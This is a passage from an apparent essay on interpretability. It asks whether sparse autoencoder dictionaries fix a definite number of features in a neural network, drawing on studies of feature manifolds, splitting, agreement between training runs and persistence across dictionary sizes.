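For large $N$ this is about $3.3/N^2$, so doubling the number of latents cuts the error to about a quarter.

If two latents may be active, the dictionary can rebuild every point exactly from the two directions on either side of it. Adding more latents still lowers the average L1, which is $\tan(\pi/N)$ divided by $\pi/N$ and falls towards 1 as $N$ grows.

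| Latents on the circle | Average squared error, one active | Average L1, two active and no error |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.182 | 1.273 |
| 8 | 0.050 | 1.055 |
| 16 | 0.013 | 1.013 |
| 32 | 0.003 | 1.003 |

No value of $N$ makes the list complete. Turning all $N$ directions by the same angle also changes none of these figures, so even a fixed $N$ doesn't determine a unique set of directions. If features are latents, the number of features on the circle is whatever $N$ we choose, whereas if features are curves, there is one.

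### Whether real dictionaries do this

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained sparse autoencoders on points on a circle. As they added latents, each one fired on a shorter arc and the loss kept falling slightly, levelling off only after dozens of latents. They worried that common curved features might use up latents that could otherwise represent rarer features.

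They modelled this as a problem of dividing $N$ latents among features. The frequency of the $i$-th most common feature is proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and the loss on a feature with $n$ latents is proportional to $n^{-\beta}$. When $\beta$ is small, a feature can take in many latents while its loss falls only slowly. If $\beta$ is greater than $\alpha$, the number of features with at least one latent grows in proportion to $N$. If $\beta$ is less than $\alpha$, it grows only as $N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, for example, ten times as many latents would represent only about five times as many features. In a simulation where only the most common feature was curved, a dictionary of 100 million latents represented just 3 million features.

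The result changed when the feature varied in strength as well as position. Michaud and colleagues spread the points over a ring, at distances between 0.5 and 2 from the centre, and the loss levelled off at about two latents per dimension. That is four for a circle, probably one in each direction along two axes. A likely reason is that the encoder switches a latent on when the input reaches far enough along a certain direction. On a circle, only inputs in a short arc do so. On a ring, a strong input pointing some way off that direction can reach as far as a weak input pointing straight along it, so a latent can't be limited to a short arc at every strength. The figures in the table assume an ideal encoder without this limitation.

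Michaud and colleagues think that varying strength is the more realistic case, which would favour the method. But they leave open whether real autoencoders waste latents on curves, because they don't know how often the true features occur or what shape they have. Many latents on one curve should have nearly identical directions, so as a partial check they looked for such latents in dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B. They found few. In one dictionary of about 262,000 latents, they examined those with a near-identical neighbour, and the neighbour was always dead. In an older image model, Inception-v1, a larger share of latents had close neighbours, but these may just have been duplicates.

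We can compare this with a curve that researchers have studied closely in a large language model. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, investigated how Claude 3.5 Haiku knows when to start a new line in text of a fixed width. The model sees only tokens, so it has to keep track of how many characters the current line already contains. Gurnee and colleagues describe its representation of this number in four ways:

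- Ten latents, from a dictionary of 10 million, each fire over a range of character counts, such as 35 to 55, and usually two are active at once.
- A six-dimensional subspace contains 95% of the variation between the average activation vectors for the counts from 1 to 150.
- A single twisting curve runs through that subspace.
- A set of 150 probes, one for each count, can be trained to read off the number.

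They call each of these "a complementary view of the same underlying object". They used the latents for initial orientation, the subspace for experiments that changed the count and so moved the line break, and the curve to explain how the model compares the count with the width of the line. The numbers ten, six, one and 150 count different things, just as the number of cards on a table differs from the number of packs. Mueller's test for conceptual relativity leads to the same conclusion, because the puzzle disappears once we say what each description is for.

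Gurnee and colleagues also report that the ten latents recur in dictionaries of different sizes, although some split according to the width of the line. So at least one real curve has a fairly stable number of latents, unlike the ideal circle. But the number ten depends partly on how the researchers selected the latents. They looked for ones that responded smoothly and whose activity varied a lot with the character count, and a different standard for "a lot" could have given a slightly different number.

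### Counting curves instead

Bhalla and colleagues conclude that interpretability should treat manifolds, such as curves and surfaces, as basic units, and not just directions. They tested five kinds of autoencoder on Llama 3.1 8B and found that none gave a curve its own small group of latents. Adding latents kept increasing the share of the variation they accounted for, well past the point where there were as many latents as the curve had dimensions. For calendar years, most autoencoders had some latents for the last digit, which fired every ten years, and others for the decade. A researcher who read the descriptions of these latents one by one would find none for "year".

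To count curves, we therefore have to work out which latents belong together. Bhalla and colleagues took three known curves, for colours, days and temperatures, picked three latents for each, and compared five ways of grouping them. Grouping by direction did not recover the curves, because two latents that together represent a plane can be at right angles. Measures of which latents tend to fire together, or tend not to, did much better. They applied one of these measures to a whole dictionary and recovered known curves, along with a new one for how uncertain a scientific measurement is. However, the comparison used only nine latents, and they call the method a workaround because some latents respond to more than one thing, which blurs the groups.

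If we count curves instead of latents, the count no longer depends on how finely a dictionary divides each curve. But we still have to decide when two curves form one shape. In Bhalla and colleagues' plots, colours lie on a bowl-shaped surface, with hue varying around it and lightness along it. We could count this as one two-dimensional feature or as two features, hue and lightness.

Bhalla and colleagues' mathematical model gives some guidance on how to count, because it treats an activation vector as a sum of points, one from each shape that is present. Every point on a cylinder is a point on a circle plus a point on a line, so a cylinder can count as one feature or two under the model. A bowl can't be split into a circle and a line, because its circles get wider towards the rim, so if the colours do form a bowl, they count as one feature.

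The same reasoning applies to years. If the vectors for 1983 and 1984 differ in the same way as those for 1993 and 1994, and so on for every decade, then we can write each year's vector as a decade vector plus a digit vector, and counting two features is as good as counting one. If the differences change from decade to decade, there is only one feature for years, although autoencoders divide it between latents for digits and latents for decades.

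## Whether dictionaries of different sizes describe the same facts

One dictionary can cover a circle of activation vectors with four latents, and another can cover it with thirty-two. The second premise of the sceptical argument is that dictionaries of different sizes, such as these, describe the same facts equally well. Putnam's examples suggest a test for this premise, which is that two descriptions are equivalent only if some rule translates every statement of each into a statement of the other.

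### Six latents and nine latents

The coloured shapes network passes the test if the colour and the shape in a picture always have the same strength. Suppose a blue square has blue at strength 3 and square at strength 3. In the dictionary of six, those two latents are active at 3 each. In the dictionary of nine, only "blue square" is active, at $3\sqrt{2} \approx 4.24$. If $f$ stands for strengths in the dictionary of six and $g$ for strengths in the dictionary of nine, then

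$$f_{\text{blue}} = \frac{g_{\text{blue square}} + g_{\text{blue circle}} + g_{\text{blue triangle}}}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad g_{\text{blue square}} = \sqrt{2}\,\min(f_{\text{blue}},\, f_{\text{square}})$$

The formula for blue gives $4.24/1.41 = 3$. The formula for combinations gives 4.24 for "blue square" and zero for "blue circle", because circle is off. The other colours and shapes work the same way.

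Each researcher can therefore restate the other's reports about any picture exactly, including the strengths. This is about as close as two dictionaries can come to the case of Carnap and the Polish logician.

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, describe a smaller example with two features, A and B, that are each on or off. One dictionary has a latent for each feature, and another has three latents, for A alone, B alone and both together. The two dictionaries have equal reconstruction error, and "A is on" in the first translates into the second as "A alone is on, or A and B are both on".

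The rule for coloured shapes also works only if each picture contains one object. Suppose a picture shows a red square next to a blue triangle, and the network adds up the colours and shapes. Red, blue, square and triangle are then all active, so the rule switches on four combinations, including a red triangle and a blue square that aren't in the picture. Together the four add up to twice the correct vector. No rule could determine which pair of objects is in the picture, because a red triangle next to a blue square produces the same vector. If the researcher with nine latents reports a red square and a blue triangle, the report contains a distinction that isn't in the activation vector.

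### When the strengths differ

Real networks have no obvious reason to give two features the same strength. Let the colour have strength $a$ and the shape strength $b$. The combination latent points halfway between them, so the best it can do is to supply $(a+b)/2$ of each, which leaves an error of

$$\left(a-\frac{a+b}{2}\right)^2+\left(b-\frac{a+b}{2}\right)^2=\frac{(a-b)^2}{2}$$

With blue at 2 and square at 1, the error is 0.5, while the dictionary of six still has no error. If "blue circle" and "blue triangle" are weakly active too, they supply some of the missing blue and can bring the error down to $(a-b)^2/4$, but they also add a little circle and a little triangle that aren't in the picture. No mixture of the nine latents can bring the error to zero when the vector has more colour than shape, or more shape than colour, because each latent adds equal amounts of both.

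Translation now works in only one direction. Six latents can describe any vector that the nine produce, but the nine cannot describe "blue is at 2 and square is at 1". If the strengths can only be 1 or 2, the longer list of 27 combination latents makes the reconstruction exact again. Whether two dictionaries are equivalent therefore depends on which strengths occur in the data.

In *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) similarly assume, in their mathematical model of absorption, that the strengths of the general and the specific feature are in a fixed ratio wherever both occur. The dictionary with absorption still rebuilds every vector exactly, but only because of this assumption.

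Even equal strengths throughout the data might not satisfy Hirsch, who calls two languages equivalent only if their sentences match in all possible circumstances. Researchers can create circumstances that the data never contain, for example by adding a direction to an activation vector to see how the network responds. If they add blue on its own, the six latents can describe the result exactly, but the nine can't.

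Relations between latents in real dictionaries also depend on the data. They met Dorrell's conditions for an ideal dictionary on the dictionaries' training data, but violated them more as the text became less similar to that data. A translation checked only on the training text could likewise fail on other text.

### Translating through the activation vector

We can also translate without a list of rules, by rebuilding the activation vector from one dictionary's latent strengths and running the other dictionary's encoder on the result. If the reconstruction is exact, the second encoder receives the original vector and gives the strengths it would have given anyway. So if two dictionaries both rebuild every vector exactly, we can translate between them, whatever latents they contain.

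This makes translation so easy that it can't settle the question by itself. For a layer of 512 neurons, we could build a dictionary of 1,024 latents, with one along each neuron's axis and one in the opposite direction. It rebuilds every vector exactly, so we can translate between it and any other exact dictionary. But it only restates the neurons' values, and about 512 of its latents are active on every input. That is no reason to think the layer has 1,024 features. A translation shows that two dictionaries contain the same information about the activation vectors, but not that they are equally good lists of features, which is a separate condition in Putnam's examples.

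Real dictionaries don't rebuild activation vectors exactly, so anything that one dictionary leaves out is also missing from the translation.

### What larger dictionaries add

Leask and colleagues measured how much a smaller dictionary leaves out. They trained eight dictionaries on one layer of GPT-2 small, doubling the size each time from 768 latents to 98,304. The average squared error fell at every step, from 2.72 to 1.14. From 3,072 latents upwards, the error fell by 40% while the average number of latents active at once (L0) stayed between 42 and 44, so this part of the improvement did not come from having more latents active.

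To find out what the extra latents did, they moved latents from one dictionary to another, a method they call stitching. A rebuilt vector is a sum of contributions from latents, so we can add a latent from the larger dictionary to the smaller one's sum. The error should fall if the latent has information that the smaller dictionary lacks, and rise if the smaller dictionary already has that information, because the sum then includes it twice.

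The dictionary of 1,536 latents has one for the phrase "make sure", and the dictionary of 768 has no close match. The most similar latent in the smaller dictionary fires on words such as "suggest" and "note", and the cosine between the two directions is only 0.35. The smaller dictionary's error is 3.29 when the "make sure" latent is active and 2.70 when it isn't. The larger dictionary's error also rises on these inputs, but only from 2.23 to 2.52.

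Other latents in the larger dictionary have counterparts in the smaller one, so Leask and colleagues swapped them instead of adding them. They linked latents from the two dictionaries if their directions were similar enough, then exchanged whole linked groups. In some groups, one latent from the smaller dictionary had split into several in the larger one. In others, a latent from the larger dictionary was linked to several in the smaller one, as a latent for "blue square" would be linked to latents for "blue" and "square".

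Most single swaps raised the error, and nearly all lowered L0. Replacing six latents with nine also raises the error and lowers L0 when colours and shapes differ in strength. But in the full sequences of swaps from one dictionary size to the next, the swaps lowered the error on average, so some of them must have made the description more accurate as well as shorter.

Splitting and combining therefore partly resemble Putnam's case, because the two dictionaries describe much the same information with different latents, though the translation is inexact. The "make sure" latent doesn't resemble it. If Carnap had counted two objects because he had overlooked $c$, he would have needed to correct his count rather than translate it.

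Additions of this kind account for roughly half of the larger dictionary's improvement over the smaller one. Of its 1,536 latents, 657 had no close match in the smaller dictionary, and adding all of them to the smaller dictionary cut its error by almost 10%. The larger dictionary's error was 18% lower than the smaller one's.

### How the sorting depends on the threshold

The figure of 657 depends on what counts as a close match. Testing every combination of latents would take too long, so Leask and colleagues classified each latent in the larger dictionary by its cosine with the latents in the smaller one. A latent counts as new if all of these cosines are below a threshold, and as a replacement otherwise. They set the threshold at 0.7 (about 46 degrees) for GPT-2. For two dictionaries of Gemma 2 2B they set it at 0.4 (about 66 degrees), because that was roughly where adding a latent began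 to hurt rather than help.

Bussmann and Leask, two of the paper's authors, had called the choice of 0.7 somewhat arbitrary in an earlier post. They also reported what happened when they added each of the 1,536 latents to the smaller dictionary on its own:

| Latents from the larger dictionary | Lowered the error | Raised the error |
|---|---|---|
| No close match (cosine up to 0.7) | 628 | 29 |
| Close match (cosine above 0.7) | 281 | 598 |

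Nearly all the latents without a close match lowered the error, but so did about a third of the supposed replacements. Counting every latent that lowers the error as new would give 909 new latents instead of 657. That is probably too many, because the L1 penalty keeps activations weaker than accurate reconstruction requires, so a near-duplicate can lower the error just by compensating for a latent that activates too weakly.

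A cosine threshold can also count a combination of existing features as new. In the coloured shapes example, the cosine between "blue square" and "blue" is $1/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.707$, so "blue square" counts as a replacement at a threshold of 0.7 and as new at 0.71, although it adds no information in either case. An equal mixture of three perpendicular features has a cosine of 0.58 with each of them, so it would count as new at the GPT-2 threshold and as a replacement at the Gemma one. Some of the 657 could therefore be combinations of features that the smaller dictionary already has.

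The cosine also compares only directions and ignores when latents fire. Suvorikova and colleagues prove that similarity in direction and similarity in firing can disagree completely, even when the reconstruction is exact. Suppose one latent fires when a feature's strength is at most 2 and another when it is above 2. They can have the same direction, and so a cosine of 1, without ever firing together. Conversely, two latents that always fire together at equal strength can have directions at right angles. Leask and colleagues found that the cosine agreed well with a measure of how much latents fire together, but they checked only pairs that scored above 0.5 on both measures, which excludes pairs like these.

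A yes-or-no threshold also hides partial matches. Suvorikova and colleagues trained five small autoencoders on the same children's stories, changing only the random starting point. Two of the autoencoders each had a latent that responded mainly to "mom", "dad" and "my". The researchers weighted each latent by how often and how strongly it fired, then matched the weight in one dictionary to the weight in the other, favoring latents with similar firing patterns. About 99% of the first latent's weight was matched to the second, but this made up only 55% of the second latent's weight.

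Accidents of training, which can make dictionaries of the same size disagree, are unlikely to explain most of the 657 latents. Leask and colleagues found that 94% of latents in their GPT-2 dictionaries had a close match in another dictionary of the same size, but only 57% of the latents in the 1,536-latent dictionary had one in the 768-latent dictionary.

### Rebuilding the latents themselves

If larger dictionaries contain many combinations, it should be possible to break these down into simpler parts. Leask and colleagues tried this by training a second autoencoder, a meta-autoencoder, on the 49,152 direction vectors in one GPT-2 autoencoder's dictionary instead of on activation vectors. The meta-autoencoder had only 2,304 dictionary entries and used about four of them on average to rebuild each direction.

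The meta-autoencoder broke the latent for Albert Einstein into entries for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. It broke the latent for the Android operating system into entries for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. These entries were similar to latents in ordinary small dictionaries. Replacing each entry with the most similar ordinary latent and retraining the encoder made the reconstruction only slightly worse. The meta-autoencoder therefore provides a rough translation from the large dictionary to a small one.

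In a test of the phrasebook, a language model read descriptions of the entries that made up a latent and tried to pick the latent's own description from five options. It was right for 73% of 1,000 latents, where guessing would give 20%. The four wrong options described random latents, so the test shows that the phrasebook usually gets the general subject right. A harder test would be to pick out Einstein from a list of German physicists.

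The meta-autoencoder explained 55% of the variance of the directions. If the directions roughly average to zero, a typical rebuilt direction is about 42 degrees from the original, a cosine of 0.74. That would only just count as a close match under the GPT-2 threshold.

The missing 45% doesn't measure how much new information the larger dictionary contains. Some of it may be specific to Einstein, and some may be noise in the directions of latents that rarely fired during training. The figure also depends on the size of the meta-autoencoder, since one with 49,152 entries could copy every direction.

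Decomposing the Einstein latent into latents for scientists, famous people and German doesn't translate it in Putnam's sense. A translation must turn each statement into one that is true in the same circumstances, and those three latents also fit an article about Max Planck. The decomposition also covers only directions and gives no rule for when the Einstein latent fires. A rough description of a latent in terms of simpler ones is evidence that it is a compound, but a full translation would have to recover the compound from its parts.

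### Comparing dictionaries at equal accuracy

A defender of the second premise can reply that a fair comparison requires dictionaries of different sizes to have the same reconstruction error. A small dictionary can match the accuracy of a larger one by having more latents active at once.

Bussmann and Leask combined latents from dictionaries of several sizes into one patchwork dictionary, adding only those without a close match among the latents already included, and retrained the directions. A patchwork of 40,214 latents had a lower error than their ordinary dictionary of 98,304, but the patchworks had many more latents active at once. A patchwork of 10,485 latents had an average L0 (the number of active latents) of about 110, compared with 44 for an ordinary dictionary of 12,288. A commenter on their post recommended always judging error and L0 together, because it is easy to mistake a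 trade-off between them for an improvement.

Ayonrinde and colleagues trained autoencoders of different sizes on images of handwritten digits and selected settings that gave the same error on test images. Small dictionaries with many active latents had latents for small parts of digits, intermediate ones had latents for pen strokes, and large ones with few active latents had latents that looked almost like whole digits. This is better evidence for the second premise than the GPT-2 dictionaries are. But equal average error doesn't mean equal error on each image, and translation through the activation vector requires each image to be reconstructed accurately.

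Equally accurate dictionaries can also differ in L0, the number of latents active on an input. In *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026) ask how many latents must be active on average to keep the error within a given limit, and how this changes if each latent has to stand for a single basic concept. In their simplified model, concepts are on or off and have perpendicular directions. Under these assumptions, the error and the average L0 of a dictionary of basic concepts add up to the average number of concepts present.

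In the coloured shapes example with every strength at 1, the dictionary of six has an L0 of 2 and no error. Removing "red", which is present in a third of the pictures, lowers L0 to 1.67 and raises the error to 0.33. The dictionary of nine has an L0 of 1 and no error, and it beats any dictionary of basic concepts.

Mencattini and colleagues prove more generally that if the most accurate dictionary at a given L0 mixes concepts, an unmixed dictionary needs a higher L0 to match its accuracy. Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, found a related tradeoff in GPT-2 large. He trained a dictionary of 20,480 latents with a penalty on any latent that a small meta-autoencoder could easily rebuild. This made the latents easier to interpret and separated, for example, the "too" of "too hot" from the "too" of "me too". But the dictionary's error was 9.3% higher than that of an ordinary dictionary with the same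 size and L0.

So "equally well" in the second premise needs a qualification, because dictionaries with the same error can still differ in L0. One way to combine error and L0 is to count the bits needed to send an activation vector at a fixed level of error. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) does this for an image model, DINOv3, and reports that sparse autoencoders whose latents switch on in small groups needed fewer bits than ordinary ones at every dictionary size.

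Even dictionaries with equal error and equal L0 might not contain the same features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), researchers built 100-entry vectors from 3,200 features they had chosen. Three kinds of autoencoder explained between 67% and 73% of the variance in these vectors but recovered almost none of the features.

These reconstructions were far from perfect, but a lower error would not necessarily fix the problem. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (Plascencia, 2026) reports 200 training runs on artificial data in which the reconstruction was nearly perfect, but the learned directions were typically far from the true ones. The median cosine between a learned direction and the closest true feature was 0.5 to 0.7, below the 0.95 that counted as recovery. About ten times too many latents were active.

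Suppose one dictionary contains the true features of such artificial data and another contains the directions that Plascencia's autoencoders learned. Both reconstruct the activation vectors almost perfectly, so we can translate between them through the vectors with little loss, but only the first is right about the features. We know this because a researcher put the features in the data. With a language model, we don't know which dictionary is right, and we can't find out from the reconstruction error.

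## Whether anything singles out one count

Reconstruction error doesn't settle which of two dictionaries is right, and according to the third premise of the sceptical argument, nothing else does either. Researchers have looked at several things that might: whether the same latents come back when they repeat the training, whether latents survive in larger dictionaries, which dictionary gives the shortest description of the data, and which is best for the job at hand. Any of these would defeat the premise if it picked out one count that didn't depend on some further choice by the researcher.

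### Agreement between runs

An autoencoder starts training from random weights, which depend on a number called the seed. The seed has nothing to do with the network under study, so if the latents stand for real parts of that network, changing the seed shouldn't change them.

Bricken and colleagues changed the network as well, training two one-layer language models on the same text from different seeds, and then a dictionary for each. They searched the second dictionary for the latent whose activations best matched those of the Arabic script latent in the first. The correlation was 0.91 over about 41 million tokens, and both latents made Arabic characters more likely as the next token. The example is favourable, since they had picked latents that were easy to analyse. It also bears only indirectly on the count, because a feature that only one network learned is still a feature of that network,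 and a list of shared features would leave it out.

A simpler test keeps the network fixed and changes only the autoencoder's seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two dictionaries of 32,768 latents on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small open language model, using the same text in the same order. They matched the latents of the two dictionaries one-to-one to maximize total similarity, once using the decoder directions and once using the encoder weights. A latent counted as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner, with a cosine of at least 0.7. Only 42% of the latents were shared, and 30% were shared between dictionaries of 131,072 latents trained on a layer of Llama 3 8B.

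Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more dictionaries for Pythia. About 35% of the latents in a typical dictionary, or roughly 11,500, had no counterpart in any of the other eight. The nine dictionaries together therefore held over 100,000 latents that only one run had found. Pooling the runs would give a list more than three times as long as any single dictionary, and the list would still be incomplete because each new run would add to it.

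The unshared latents were not all noise. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1 for how well it predicted where the latent fired. The latent paired with it in the other dictionary responded to fragments of words, often in languages other than English.

The share also depended on the training setup. It fell with larger dictionaries and with more latents active at once, and it rose with longer training. It was higher for autoencoders with an L1 penalty than for TopK autoencoders, which keep the $k$ strongest latents on each input and set the rest to zero. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a "pragmatically useful decomposition" rather than a complete list of the features the model uses.

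### Stable latents and stable regions

When a latent does not reappear in a new dictionary, the result leaves open whether the new dictionary fails to capture something or represents the same thing with different directions. To find out, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 dictionaries of 16,384 latents on one layer of GPT-2. For each latent, they counted how many of the other 95 dictionaries had a latent whose cosine similarity to it was at least 0.7.

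Latents reappeared in about 75% of the runs on average, but few were close to that average. Many reappeared in nearly every run, and a smaller group in almost none. Those that reappeared in at least 95% of runs contributed most to the reconstruction and the model's predictions. Gerasimov and colleagues switched off some of these, and in a separate test switched off four times as many of the latents that reappeared in at most 5% of runs, since those fire less often. Switching off the stable latents did far more damage to both the reconstruction and the predictions. The unstable ones mostly responded to surface features of the text, such as word fragments and punctuation.

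Gerasimov and colleagues think that the unstable latents are different descriptions of the same regions of the space. A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose one run finds three latents along the perpendicular axes of a three-dimensional space, and another finds these:

$$\left(\tfrac23,\tfrac23,-\tfrac13\right),\quad \left(-\tfrac13,\tfrac23,\tfrac23\right),\quad \left(\tfrac23,-\tfrac13,\tfrac23\right)$$

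These are also perpendicular and have length one. The highest cosine between a latent of the first run and one of the second is 0.67, so at a threshold of 0.7 no latent in one run matches any in the other. Yet both runs' latents span the same three dimensions, and either set can rebuild the vector $(1, 1, 1)$ exactly with all three latents at strength 1.

In GPT-2, the unstable latents of a run took up the equivalent of 59% to 65% of the dimensions, compared with about 80% for the stable ones. Any two subspaces that each fill 60% of a space must share at least a fifth of it, so some overlap between runs is automatic. Better evidence comes from a classifier that Gerasimov and colleagues trained to tell unstable latents from the rest by their directions alone. It did almost as well on a different run as on the run they had trained it on.

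If this account is right, runs can find the same region but different latents in it. The region has a definite number of dimensions, but that doesn't give the number of features, since Elhage and colleagues' networks stored five features in two dimensions.

The stable latents look more promising as a basis for a count. Few latents reappear in a middling share of runs, so moving the cut-off from 95% to 90% would probably not change the number of stable latents much. The number of reproducible latents is therefore fairly definite for a given dictionary size and training method.

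How much runs agree depends a good deal on the method, however. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) suspected that runs disagree partly because an ordinary encoder computes the activation strengths in a single step and gets them slightly wrong. Their method, ConSDL, replaces the encoder with repeated small corrections that find the best strengths for each input, and only then adjusts the directions. It also penalizes latents that fire together and point in nearly the same direction.

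Choi and colleagues first tried this on artificial data with between 3,072 and 12,288 known features. ConSDL recovered the features almost perfectly in all 16 settings, including those where ordinary autoencoders failed. Across methods and settings, runs that agreed more closely with each other were also closer to the true features, with a correlation of 0.90 for the directions. This is a reason to treat agreement as evidence that the features found are the true ones, though all of these data sets were built from a true dictionary. Choi and colleagues say that agreement doesn't establish that a dictionary is the true one.

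They then trained dictionaries of 12,288 latents on activation vectors from CLIP, a model that relates images to text. ConSDL found about 9,000 latents that recurred across seeds with a cosine above 0.7, while an ordinary autoencoder found about 4,000. The network, dictionary size and threshold were the same, so changing the training method alone more than doubled the number of reproducible latents.

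A better method does not by itself make 9,000 closer to the truth, because ConSDL also found more reproducible latents as the dictionary grew. Its dictionary of 3,072 latents had one for golden retrievers, which corresponded to six in the dictionary of 12,288, for features such as fur, tails, muzzle shapes and puppies. The larger dictionary also allowed four times as many active latents, but an ordinary autoencoder and a TopK one kept nearly the same retriever latent at both sizes. ConSDL therefore had both the most agreement between runs and the most splitting, and its runs agreed on a different list of latents at each size.

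Agreement between runs is also easy to get from a deterministic method. Principal component analysis, a standard way to find the directions in which data vary most, gives the same directions every time on the same data. It gives as many directions as the space has dimensions, but researchers don't take that to be the number of features.

Dictionaries match much less well when the training data change. Peng and colleagues studied two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector, and trained dictionaries on five collections of texts, some of which overlapped. Between 26% and 59% of the latents in one dictionary had a match in a dictionary trained on another collection. For principal components, the median was 1%. Sparse dictionaries therefore capture something that isn't peculiar to one sample of text, but the share of latents that match depends on the texts. Between the two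 embedding models, about 11,000 of 131,072 latents matched when the researchers required a correlation of 0.7 between their activations, and about 27,000 when they required 0.5.

### Persistence across sizes

Peng and colleagues' theory of atomic features would explain why some latents recur and others don't. It assumes that a network has $M$ basic directions $a_1, \dots, a_M$, called atoms, and that its activation vector for any input $x$ is

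$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{M} z_i(x)\,a_i$$

where no strength $z_i(x)$ is negative and at most $K$ of them are above zero. The atoms must also be distinct enough for the strengths to be recoverable from the vector. Peng and colleagues require that for some fixed $\gamma > 0$, and for every list of weights $v$ with at most $2K$ entries other than zero,

$$\Big\lVert \sum_i v_i a_i \Big\rVert \;\ge\; \gamma\,\lVert v \rVert$$

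If two different choices of $K$ atoms produced the same vector, their difference would be a combination of at most $2K$ atoms that cancelled out, which the condition rules out. On this theory, the number of features is $M$.

Any dictionary that researchers can train probably has fewer than $M$ latents. Peng and colleagues' main result, which they call the recovery principle, says what a dictionary of $m < M$ latents will contain. Let $p_i$ be the share of inputs on which atom $i$ is active, and let $T(m)$ be the sum of these shares over all atoms except the $m$ most common. If each atom is sometimes active without any given other atom, and the dictionary allows $K$ active latents, then a nearly optimal dictionary has a latent close to atom $i$ whenever

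$$p_i \ge C\,T(m)$$

for a constant $C$ that doesn't depend on $m$ or $M$. As the dictionary grows, $T(m)$ shrinks, so atoms that already qualified still qualify and rarer ones join them. The guarantee is modest. If the $i$-th most common atom has a frequency proportional to $1/i^2$, the guaranteed number of atoms grows as $\sqrt{m}$, and a dictionary 64 times as large is sure to contain only eight times as many. In Peng and colleagues' simulations, autoencoders recovered many more atoms than the proof guarantees.

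The theory predicts that many latents in a small dictionary will have a match in every larger one. To test this, Peng and colleagues trained dictionaries of nine sizes, from 512 to 131,072, on about 90 million vectors from each embedding model. They paired off the latents of each dictionary with those of each larger one, and called a latent persistent if it had a partner every time with a cosine of at least 0.7. These are the results for Google's Gemini Embedding 2:

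| Dictionary size | Larger dictionaries it had to match | Matched in another run of the same size | Persistent | Persistent if 128 latents may be active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 8 | 470 (92%) | 303 (59%) | 221 (43%) |
| 4,096 | 5 | 3,564 (87%) | 2,974 (73%) | 2,405 (59%) |
| 32,768 | 2 | 17,856 (54%) | 15,881 (48%) | 12,893 (39%) |

The number of persistent latents hardly depends on the seed. With another seed, the three dictionaries had 293, 2,979 and 15,998 of them. This is evidence for the theory, because other work had suggested that few latents would survive so many changes of size.

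But we can't use persistence alone to determine how many features there are, because the count depends on which dictionary we start from. The number of persistent latents rises from 303 to 15,881 as the dictionary grows 64-fold, with no sign of levelling off. We also can't start from the largest dictionary, because there is no larger one to match its latents against.

The number might still be useful as a lower bound. If every persistent latent stands for a different feature, the Gemini model has at least 15,881 features. That figure is the least well tested in the column, because those latents had to match only two larger dictionaries, while the 2,974 from the dictionary of 4,096 had to match five. The bound also depends on the number of active latents. In the dictionary of 32,768, raising that number from 64 to 128 cut the persistent latents by about a fifth for the Gemini model, but increased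 them from 12,750 to 13,609 for the other model, Nvidia's Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B.

A more basic problem is that several persistent latents can stand for one feature. Suppose activation vectors form a circle, and dictionaries cover it with 4, 8, 16 and 32 evenly spaced latents. However we rotate these dictionaries relative to one another, each latent is within 22.5 degrees of the nearest latent in a larger dictionary (a cosine of at least 0.92). Every latent is therefore persistent, although the circle has no privileged directions and is arguably one feature. So a threshold of 0.7 can't distinguish recovered atoms from evenly spaced latents on a curve. Peng and colleagues would reply that curves are themselves combinations of atoms, and they show that small sets of latents can reproduce the curved arrangements of dates and colours. But on that view, the lower bound holds only if the theory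 is already true.

### Latents that disappear and return

The same experiments bear on feature splitting. Peng and colleagues looked for latents that respond to words starting with "a", and measured what share of the words with each two-letter beginning they caught. They did this for the Gemini dictionaries of three sizes:

| Dictionary size | "ab" words | "ap" words | "as" words |
|---|---|---|---|
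| 512 | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 95% | 93% | 98% |

In the middle dictionary, separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as" had replaced the general latent in many cases. The largest had latents for the two-letter beginnings and a general one that fired on all of them.

Peng and colleagues explain this by the number of latents available. Their example is a family of three atoms, for pets, dogs and cats, in which the pet atom is active whenever either of the others is. With one latent for the family, the autoencoder learns a general direction. With two, it does best with "pet and dog" and "pet and cat", so the general latent disappears. With three, it can have all the atoms. Peng and colleagues call the compounds molecules and predict that these break up in a large enough dictionary.

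This conflicts with the view that splitting goes on forever. Dorrell's unlimited dictionary used one latent per input because the L1 penalty always falls when one latent replaces two. Peng and colleagues' autoencoders have no such penalty. They are allowed a fixed number of active latents, and if that number is large enough, merging two latents into one gains nothing. When the researchers gave the smaller dictionaries as many active latents as the largest, the dip in the table disappeared.

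So the theory makes the dictionary size matter less only by making the number of active latents matter more, and a researcher has to choose that number without knowing $K$. Peng and colleagues mention a suggestion to check the choice by seeing whether the latents' directions are nearly perpendicular. For the latents that best detected words starting with "a" and its two-letter combinations, the median cosine fell from 0.144 in the dictionary of 32,768 to 0.008 in the largest. However, features that a network stores in superposition don't have to be perpendicular, and related ones might in fact point in similar directions.

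The theory also allows a definite number without definite directions. If a "dog" atom with strength $z_j$ is active only when the "pet" atom with strength $z_i$ is, then for any $\lambda \ge 0$

$$z_i a_i + z_j a_j = (z_i + \lambda z_j)\,a_i + z_j\,(a_j - \lambda a_i)$$

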